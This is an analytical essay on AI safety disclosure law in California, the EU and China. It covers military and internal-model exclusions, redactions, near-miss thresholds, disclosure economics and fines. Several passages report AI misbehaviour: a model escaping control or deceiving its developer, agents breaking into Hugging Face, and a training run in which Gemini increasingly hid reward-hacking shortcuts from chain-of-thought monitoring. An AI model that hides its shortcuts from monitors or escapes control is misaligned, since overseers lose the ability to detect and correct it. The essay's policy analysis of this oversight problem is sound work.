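SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the Act's duties depend on that definition, including a large developer's thresholds, mitigations, assessments and published summaries. If a US agency lawfully used a model to break into another country's power grid, the developer would not have to assess or report the danger to that country. The Act's ban on materially false statements about risk also applies only to catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a misleading statement about military work. The Act doesn't define "lawful". A foreign government might argue that such an operation broke international law and so wasn't lawful, but a Californian court would probably start with American law.

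Legislators added the exclusion late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists it among the amendments made to meet opponents' objections. A state legislature should have little role in supervising the US armed forces anyway, so the exclusion isn't evidence that developers have something to hide.

Under another clause, the Act does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. Suppose the Defense Department buys a special version of a model under a contract that forbids the developer from revealing its test results. Because the department is a third party, giving it the model appears to count as deployment, which would normally require a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment. Under this clause the contract would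 prevail and the developer would not publish the summary, but its other duties would remain.

SB 53 also gives way to federal law, but passing a law or issuing a regulation is fairly public. A contract needs only an agency and the developer, and if it is classified, a foreign reader may never learn that it displaced a disclosure duty. The four American developers with military awards could agree to such terms, though the awards alone don't show that any of them has.

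### Redactions and near-misses

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some redactions are in a foreign government's interest. Suppose a developer blacks out the steps of a test in which its model helped to make a pathogen, and notes that it did so for public safety. The redaction protects people abroad as well as in California, and a foreign official can learn from the note that the test took place. Redactions for national security are less informative, because the developer can keep the description vague, or omit it, if a fuller one would reveal the secret. The Act doesn't require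 the developer to send the original to anyone. California's attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but a foreign government has no comparable right. Even a report with no redactions may be incomplete, because the law requires summaries, and a developer can write one that leaves out the sensitive subject.

SB 53 also leaves out most near-misses. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, with property damage alone counting only above $1 billion. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $300 million of damage to a foreign bank without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report the incident only if it fell into the fourth category, which covers a model deceiving its developer.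 The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that a serious loss of control need not injure anyone.

The Act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage. However, that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't create a duty to report.

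The threshold excludes the reports that would be most useful abroad. A foreign government would hear about a disaster that killed 50 people even if the developer didn't report it, but would be much less likely to hear about a near-miss. Near-misses are also more common than disasters, so they offer more evidence of how carefully a company works. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but a single death or serious harm to property is enough. California's definition is not limited to harm in the United States, however, so 50 deaths in Manchester would count.

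### Military systems in Europe and China

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, excludes an AI system entirely if its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, whether a public body or a private company uses it. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the legislators excluded these systems because they considered public international law a better framework for regulating lethal force and because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

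The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A system that a company sells for both civilian and military purposes stays within the Act, but its military use does not. If a developer sold the same assistant to European banks and the French army, it would still have to meet its duties for the product, but those duties would not cover the army's use of it. Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, whereas the exclusions for research refer to "AI systems or AI models". A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe would therefore struggle to argue that having a military customer exempts the model from Articles 53 and 55.

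*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left the military exclusion unchanged. The exclusion's exact scope remains uncertain. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, a court might bring the exclusion into line with earlier EU case law, and national security is hard to separate from public security.

China's filing rules leave similar gaps in a different way. Under Article 2 of the 2023 Interim Measures, as translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the rules do not apply to companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) read this as excluding research and internal applications. A military system would be excluded for the same reason. A model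 that a Chinese company offered only to customers abroad also seems to be excluded, so those customers' governments might have no filing to use as evidence.

The rules are narrower still because they require a security assessment only for services able to shape opinion or mobilise people. An earlier draft required one before a provider offered any generative AI service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The limit suits a regulator concerned with what Chinese citizens read, but it could miss a tool for designing proteins. Such a tool might be more dangerous to the rest of the world than any chatbot, yet have no obvious capacity to mobilise anyone.

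Under these laws, a developer with extensive military work can publish much the same documents as a developer with none. A report that doesn't mention military use therefore gives a foreign government almost no evidence about whether the developer does such work.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal versions can differ from released ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and the company may let a model read its private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders also get none of the evidence that follows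 a release, such as user complaints or tests by independent researchers.

Automating AI research is the use that matters most to other states. When a model helps design its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and be better at AI research. A company and its home state could then move well ahead of their rivals while the company's public reports still described an older product. A foreign official comparing those reports would underestimate the gap. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, though that doesn't mean research progressed four times as fast.

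SB 53's framework requirements cover internal use, including a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" in-house. Kwon and Casper object that the Act never defines "extensively". They add that a company decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. For example, engineers might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it and give it new tools every day through February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change seemed important. In any case, a developer must publish a transparency report only when a third party gets the model. SB 53 would originally have made internal risk assessments public too, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for a state office, normally every quarter.

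The law is less settled in Europe. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most models that a company uses in its own operations, because the company usually builds the model into a larger system and puts that system into service for its own use. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides and calls the matter "an open question". The European Commission describes research and development before release as exempt. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also refers to use "in the Union", so an American company that used a model only in San Francisco could argue that the definition doesn't cover it, unless the model's output was used in Europe. Even if the Act does cover purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive only a general safety framework for them, without the detailed model report that comes with a release.

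### A proposal for reporting on internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed a list of things to report. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. They reason that a model with access to the training pipeline is a concern whether or not customers have it.

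| Category | What developers would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; benchmark scores; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can follow progress and notice sudden jumps | Competitors learn about strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can estimate how serious an internal accident could be | Competitors learn about workflows; high autonomy may attract criticism |
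| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to evade safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; responses to bad behaviour | Outsiders can judge internal controls | Companies may avoid looking closely at themselves, or excuse poor practice by pointing to worse competitors |

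If companies won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items: how internal capabilities differ from public ones, which safeguards are in place, what bad behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They want a new report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. To limit the risks, developers would publish short summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

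That compromise is reasonable for California, but it would leave a foreign government with only the summaries. Encouraging a race is also more dangerous between states than between companies. If an American developer announced that it had moved most of its computing power to automated research, the Chinese government might respond by directing more resources to its own laboratories. The proposal still has merit, since the first of the four priorities alone would show the official whether the product she has been reading about is close to the company's best model.

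Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains a problem, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record that others can later use against them. This seems optimistic for a model that nobody outside the company examines.

### The value of evidence about accidents

A defender of these laws could reply that they were never meant to reveal military intentions, and that evidence about accidents is useful on its own. An engineered virus or a self-spreading cyberattack could cross borders even if no one in Washington intended it. Foreign governments and developers also share an interest in preventing accidents, which makes developers more believable on that subject than on national power. A reader can also learn more from a test result than its author intended. If a report shows that a model can find serious flaws in widely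 used software, a foreign defence ministry learns something about what the US government could do with that model.

The reply is mostly right, especially when the foreign government is an ally. The official in London probably has more to fear from an American accident than from an American attack, and SB 53's documents are directly relevant to the risk of accidents.

It works less well for a rival. A model that reliably follows its operator's instructions is less likely to cause an accident and more useful as a weapon, so good evidence of control might increase Beijing's worries about intent. Tests of a public model's refusals are also weak evidence about a version that the developer has adapted for a government customer. The exclusions leave out some accidents as well as intentions. If an AI-run military cyber operation spread beyond its target, other countries would experience it as an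 accident, but SB 53 might treat it as lawful federal activity.

### What developers volunteer

Voluntary disclosure has done most to fill the gap on internal models. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and described a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also disclosed that it had tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before staff began using it widely. OpenAI has explained how it monitors its own coding agents for misalignment. A researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026 METR published an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues cite these cases as signs that further disclosure is feasible. METR's findings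 are stronger evidence for a foreign official than a developer's own summary, but each disclosure depended on company consent, and the official can't count on companies agreeing again.

Developers can also voluntarily report near-misses that fall below SB 53's threshold, and the Act encourages them to include more in their published reports than it requires. However, they must explain redactions only in documents they publish to comply with the law, so they can leave material out of a purely voluntary report without disclosing the omission.

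Military use is the hardest gap to fill through voluntary disclosure. Even Charnock and colleagues' list has no question about government or military customers. A company could volunteer that it does no military work, or publish the limits it sets on such work. But if it holds a classified contract, it can't lawfully reveal the details, and a foreign government would have to ask the US government.

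## What choosing to disclose signals, and what a legal duty removes

Suppose no law requires an American developer to disclose whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, and the developer releases the model without publishing anything on the question. An official in London might take the silence as bad news. Economic theory gives her a strong reason to do so, but only under conditions that mostly don't hold in AI safety.

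### Why silence can be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called "unraveling", in 1981. Grossman was writing about warranties and product quality, but the reasoning carries over to safety. In a simple example, five developers have tested their models for safety, and each privately knows its own model's score. The scores run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one developer at each. Each developer can publish its score or keep quiet. Readers can check any published score, so nobody lies. Publishing costs nothing, and every developer wants readers to think as well of its model as possible.

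If five developers with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 all stay silent, a reader can only assume that each has the average score, 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 score higher than that, so they publish. The reader now knows that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3 and lowers her estimate to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is left, and the reader knows its score even if it stays silent.

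If disclosure worked this way, a disclosure law would add nothing. Every developer except the worst would publish to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and the official would be right to assume that any developer that didn't publish was the worst.

### Conditions that fail for AI safety

The biggest problem is that disclosures are hard to check. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies each year on how open they are, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but reveal little about their methods, often too little for outsiders to reproduce the results. A developer with poor safety results might therefore claim good ones. Readers discount such claims as a result, so a developer whose results really are good gains less by publishing them.

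Publishing also has drawbacks. A detailed result can help attackers, and in Ding's model of safety warnings it can reveal to rivals how far ahead a developer is. Suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing slightly more than one point on the five-point scale. The developers with a 5 and a 4 still publish, since they gain two points and one and a half points respectively. The developer with a 3 would gain only one point, so it stays silent, as do those with a 1 and a 2. An official who assumed that every silent developer had a 1 would be wrong about two of the three.

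A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test. Unraveling, in which developers disclose because readers would take silence as bad news, requires readers to know that the test was run. If they can't tell a bad result from a missing one, they will judge silence less harshly, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to test. A legal duty to test, such as the one Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes on developers of models with systemic risk, removes the excuse that no test was run.

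Rosenstock notes that a public signal can mean different things to different receivers. For example, a high score on a hacking test may attract a developer's corporate customers but alarm a foreign defence ministry. If the developer withholds the score, a foreign official can't easily tell which audience it had in mind.

### A laboratory test of unraveling

Even when all the conditions hold, readers have to work out what silence means. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a game very close to the example above to test whether people do this. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or show nothing. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, every sender with a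 2 or more should show the number, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

The senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to judge missing numbers generously, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

That last finding should worry a foreign ministry. A player in a laboratory can see the number after each round and learn from it, but an official may never find out what a silent developer knew, or may find out years later from an accident. Professional analysts are probably more suspicious than experimental subjects guessing numbers for small payments, but without feedback it is hard to judge how suspicious to be. An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "understand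 the sound of silence", and governments reading safety reports may need the same help.

A disclosure law can help readers who aren't sceptical enough, because it makes developers state some things they could otherwise leave out. Before SB 53, a reader had to notice that a system card didn't mention outside testers. Large developers must now state in their transparency reports how far third parties took part, even if none did.

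### A comparison in numbers

The same law also removes information, because the official can no longer learn anything from a developer's choice to publish. An example with made-up figures shows how much this could matter. The official initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Without a law, 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones publish a safety report. Under a legal duty, all of them publish, so she has to rely on whether the report contains a reassuring statement, for example that the model stayed below a dangerous threshold. Careful developers make that statement 90% of the time, and the table gives two possible rates for careless ones.

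| What the official sees | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Her belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty: the developer publishes | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| No duty: the developer stays silent | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |
| Duty: the developer publishes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Duty, careless developers seldom reassure: reassuring statement | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
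| The same: no reassuring statement | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| Duty, careless developers often reassure: reassuring statement | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| The same: no reassuring statement | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |

If the duty leads most careless developers to avoid the false reassurance, perhaps because they fear a fine, the official ends up 75% confident, slightly more than the 73% she would have reached after a voluntary report. If the duty doesn't have this effect, the statutory report raises her confidence only from 50% to 53%.

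Voluntary publication has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.67. A mandated reassurance has the same ratio, and so is equally strong evidence, when careless developers give it 33.75% of the time. This break-even point doesn't depend on her starting belief, since both ratios multiply the same starting odds.

But the 34% break-even point applies only to good news. An official may care more about spotting a dangerous developer than about being reassured, and for that purpose the law can still be useful when careless developers give the reassurance more often than that. Suppose they give it half the time. A reassuring statement then raises her belief to only 64%, but a report without one lowers it to 17%, below the 22% that follows from voluntary silence. The mandated report gives a clearer warning than voluntary silence as long as careless developers give the reassurance no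 more than 65% of the time. Above that rate, it is less informative in both directions.

All this assumes that careful and careless developers write equally reassuring voluntary reports, so that only the decision to publish tells them apart. That assumption is harsh, because customers may punish a company for a false report, and SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the documents the law requires. If 90% of careful voluntary publishers gave the reassurance and only 60% of careless ones did, a reassuring voluntary report would have a combined ratio of 4 and raise her belief to 80%. A mandated statement could match that only if careless developers made it no more than 22.5% of the time.

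The 80% and 30% figures are also open to challenge, because they assume that a careless developer finds publishing unattractive. Social pressure can cause pooling even without a law. Once customers and journalists expect every serious company to have a safety report, careless developers will publish one as well. If 70% of them did, voluntary publication would raise her belief to 53%, no better than the weaker version of the law.

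### Going beyond the legal minimum

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that a duty sets only a minimum, which developers are free to exceed. The signal is then publishing more than the law requires, rather than publishing at all. Suppose that 60% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones attach a full report from an outside tester. Even if the mandated statement is nearly worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, adding the outside report raises the official's estimate that the developer is careful to about 77%, higher than voluntary publication raised it before the law. If the developer adds nothing, her estimate falls to 36%. The calculation assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent given the developer's type, which somewhat overstates the result.

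Accounting researchers were studying how mandatory and voluntary disclosure interact long before AI companies wrote safety reports. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, used a formal model to show that what a firm must disclose is crucial to what it chooses to volunteer. Others have read her model as implying that more firms volunteer information when a duty exists. Mark Bagnoli and Susan Watts, in a 2007 paper on supplementary disclosures, examined managers whose private information helps investors interpret the mandatory report. AI developers have plenty of similar information. For example, SB 53 requires a summary of test results, and a developer could add how it chose the threshold and how close the model came to it.

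*Disclosure Substitution* complicates this reply. In its model, managers can redact parts of a detailed mandatory report, such as a financial statement, and can also volunteer a summary figure, such as an earnings forecast. Managers who redact are more likely to volunteer a figure. An AI developer might likewise redact its detailed pathogen results and then publish a blog post saying that overall risk is low. An official would be wrong to count that post as going beyond the legal minimum, and would do better to give credit only for extra material that is at least as specific as what the law requires.

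A disclosure duty can also change what companies outside it disclose. Breuer, Hombach and Mueller, in *When You Talk, I Remain Silent*, found that unregulated firms published less when regulated firms disclosed, and that the effect was larger when those disclosures revealed more about the unregulated firms. Something similar could happen below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up with a model much like a large competitor's might publish less and let readers draw conclusions about its model from the competitor's report. Foreign governments would then know more about the largest companies and less about the others, including developers they had barely heard of. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, also warn that enforcing mandatory disclosure could have unintended effects on firms' incentives to disclose voluntarily.

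None of these results applies directly to AI safety disclosures. Auditors check financial statements, and a company's later earnings show whether its forecast was accurate, but safety reports have no comparable later test. Still, the research gives reason to doubt that developers will volunteer the same information after a disclosure law as they did before it.

*Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure* (2021) presents a model in which mandatory disclosures are asymmetric, with conservative reporting of bad news. This is consistent with the laboratory results, where senders disclosed their good numbers voluntarily. If developers will publish favourable results anyway, a legislature that can require only a few disclosures should require the unfavourable ones. SB 53 follows this logic by requiring incident reports, but its high reporting threshold excludes most bad news.

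### Promises made in Seoul and Hiroshima

AI developers had several years to show what they would disclose by choice, and some had promised a lot. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the model had undergone pre-release testing, the kind of assurance a model card is supposed to support. Google later published a card. Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail, and that AI safety experts criticised both. OpenAI said it would not release a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o.

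An official who applied the figures in the table mechanically would have cut her confidence in Google to 22% on release day and raised it to 73% when the card appeared. Both changes seem wrong, because Google's silence was at least partly delay and the card was thin. She would have learned more from how late and how detailed the card was than from its existence. OpenAI's explanation suggests another weakness in voluntary promises, since the company making the promise also decides when it applies. Under SB 53, computing power determines whether a model counts as frontier, regardless of the company's other products.

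The Seoul commitments did get companies to write safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published after the summit against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores.

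These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may overstate or understate what they do. Still, the official could have learned little from the mere fact that a company had published a framework, since both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the twelve companies had done that. Particular commitments distinguished the companies better. For instance, only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned an adjacent role without describing it in detail, and the median score on that criterion was 0%.

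The G7 countries made a similar attempt through their Hiroshima Process, named after the city that hosted their 2023 summit. Its code of conduct, as Fortune noted, asks companies to tell the public what their advanced systems can and can't do and which uses they suit. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about the code. The questionnaire gives a foreign reader answers to questions the company didn't choose, which a company's own report usually doesn't. If one company describes its outside testing and another answers the same question in generalities, she can see the difference. But participation is voluntary, and the answers describe a company's general practices, so she can't tell from them whether a particular model is safe.

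### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies and goes back further than these other records. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics from training data and computing power to how people use the finished model. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

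Part of the fall may reflect changes in measurement. Stanford HAI, the Stanford institute for AI research, notes that 2025 was the first year the index changed its original indicators. In 2024 every company also submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and because the disclosure was voluntary, it didn't have to explain why it stopped.

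The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored in the middle, though they are among the companies a foreign government would most want to tell apart. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This mild form of pooling occurred before SB 53 took effect. It weakens the case against mandates, because the leading companies had already mostly stopped using disclosure to set themselves apart, leaving little signal for a law to remove.

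However, the index measures general openness, so the official shouldn't read it as a ranking of safety. Much of IBM's lead came from disclosures that have little to do with pathogens or loss of control, and it satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The index does give her one useful comparison across borders. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the researchers scored for the first time, came out in the same middle group as the leading American developers, so nationality was a fairly weak guide to a developer's general openness.

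### Google reports its own mistake

In October 2026, a little over nine months after SB 53 took effect, Google voluntarily disclosed an unflattering training mistake. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mentions of hacking fell by 61% over the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable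 run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Courts tend to give extra weight to a statement that harms the person making it, which lawyers call an admission against interest, because people seldom invent such things. For the same reason, the official can be confident that the error happened. The same report has the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google would want foreign governments to believe this whether or not it was true, so the official has less reason to accept it without seeing how Google reached it.

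It is harder to say whether the admission shows that Google is careful. A careful developer is less likely to make an error like this, but more likely to look for it and report it. Suppose that 20% of careful developers make the error and half of those find and report it, so 10% of careful developers publish an admission. If 60% of careless developers make the error and 10% of those report it, 6% of careless developers publish one, and the admission raises the official's belief that Google is careful from 50% to about 63%. If 20% of those report it instead, 12% publish one, and the admission lowers her belief to about 45%. She needs some idea of how often careless developers report their errors to know whether the admission should raise or lower her belief.

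An admission is also a stronger signal when it is more damaging to the company making it, and this one did Google fairly little harm. Google described the run as small and "not part of any production model", so no customer was using the affected system. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so the admission also supported Google's current policy. But SB 53 has no category that plainly covers an error in a small experimental run, and Google could have left it out without anyone noticing. The figures are also specific enough for other laboratories to test.

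Anthropic's experience suggests what a more damaging disclosure looks like. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, a model its own staff used, to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research softened the criticism by noting that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on being able to read the model's reasoning, so the error left the company's main safety argument largely intact. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

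That comparison may be fair, but it gives developers a reason not to disclose such errors. If foreign governments respond to Google's figures by treating Gemini as unusually prone to hidden shortcuts, other companies will be less willing to publish the results of similar checks, and the governments won't know what those checks found.

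## Penalties for false statements and the chance of being caught

In the made-up example of the official in London, a mandated reassurance was as good evidence as voluntary publication only if careless developers gave it at most about 34% of the time. A legislature can discourage false reassurances by raising the fine for lying or by making punishment more likely. California, the EU and China have made very different choices about both.

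### When lying pays

Economists have often analysed deterrence as Gary Becker did in 1968, by comparing what an offender gains with what it should expect to lose. The expected fine for a false safety statement is p × q × F, where p is the chance that an enforcer discovers the lie, q is the chance that it then obtains a penalty, and F is the size of the fine. If p is 25% and q is 20%, the chance of punishment is 5%. A developer that cares only about the fine will lie whenever it gains more than the expected fine.

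A developer could gain a lot by lying. Suppose an honest test result would force it to hold back a model for a month while it improved the safeguards, and that a month of sales brings €20 million in profit. If the chance of punishment were 5%, the fine would have to exceed €400 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that profit. Customers, staff and investors may also punish a lie, but they could do so without a disclosure law.

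### California's ban and its exemption

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Both bans cover blog posts as well as the required documents.

The bans do not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer says its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and an outside laboratory later shows that it can. If the developer had run a competent trial and found no effect, it probably didn't violate the Act. If it sincerely believed the claim but had never run a trial, a court might well find the claim unreasonable. If its own trial had shown that the model helped, it could hardly claim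 good faith. The published statement would be the same in all three cases, so an enforcer would need the company's internal records to tell them apart.

Safety testing is a young field, and careful developers will sometimes be wrong. If every mistake could bring a fine, they would have a reason to publish less, which is a good argument for the exemption. But the exemption also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a weak test with a reassuring result may be enough to make a false statement seem reasonable.

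The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework can't escape liability by showing that it acted in good faith. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the exemption and the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

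The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the Act but faces no fine under it. The Attorney General might instead be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 per violation under that law, along with any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. Surrendering profits could be a stronger deterrent than either fine, because the amount rises with what the company gained.

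### Fines in Brussels and Beijing

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine when a provider, intentionally or negligently, breaches its main duties or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing a request is punishable on its own.

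The EU's rule is wider than California's because it may penalize an incomplete answer, but narrower because it covers only what a provider tells the regulator. The AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about a model's risks, although a misleading blog post might break consumer law. The EU's larger fine therefore applies to answers that the official in London will usually not see. She may still benefit indirectly, because a developer that told the public one thing and the Commission another would give a regulator evidence that it had lied.

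The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. A developer with €2 billion a year in European sales would lose €500 million in revenue if it were off the market for three months, which could hurt more than a fine.

Article 33 of China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms penalizes providers that obtain an algorithm filing by hiding information or submitting false materials. The Cyberspace Administration or its local counterpart cancels the filing and issues a warning or a public criticism. In serious cases it also orders the provider to suspend updates and fines it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about €12,500). The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI set no fines but refer to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and allow regulators to suspend a service in serious cases.

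A fine of €12,500 wouldn't worry a large developer, but losing access to the Chinese public would. That risk gives the developer a good reason to be truthful about prohibited content, but much less reason to be truthful about pathogens, which its regulator barely asks about.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | China's algorithm filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods covered | Statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, compliance with their frameworks | Answers to the Commission's formal requests | Materials submitted to obtain a filing |
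| Defence or limit | Statement made in good faith and reasonable | Provider neither intentional nor negligent | None stated in Article 33 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 100,000 yuan |
| Other sanctions in the same rules | None for false statements | Restriction or withdrawal from the EU market | Cancelled filing, suspended updates |
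| Enforcer | The Attorney General alone | The Commission, through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration and its local counterparts |

### What a 5% chance of punishment is worth

If a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover has a 5% chance of being punished for a false statement, its expected fine in California is at most 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, per violation. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million, so the expected fine is at most €15 million. California's original $10 million cap would have raised the maximum expected fine there to only $500,000.

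Neither amount would deter the developer that stood to gain €20 million from releasing its model a month early. The EU would need to raise the chance of punishment to just under 7%. In California, even certain punishment for a single violation wouldn't be enough. At a 5% chance of success, and treating one dollar as one euro, the Attorney General would have to threaten penalties for 400 violations. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so nobody yet knows whether repeating a false claim in ten documents counts as one violation or ten.

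To estimate how much the official's beliefs should change, suppose that 90% of careful developers give a true reassurance and that, without a penalty, 90% of careless developers would give a false one. The careless developers' gains from lying are spread evenly between zero and €50 million, and each lies only if its gain exceeds the expected fine. The official initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless.

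| Regime and chance of punishment | Expected fine | Careless developers that still give the reassurance | Likelihood ratio | Her belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 5% | $50,000 | 89.9% | 1.0 | 50% |
| California, 100% | $1 million | 88.2% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
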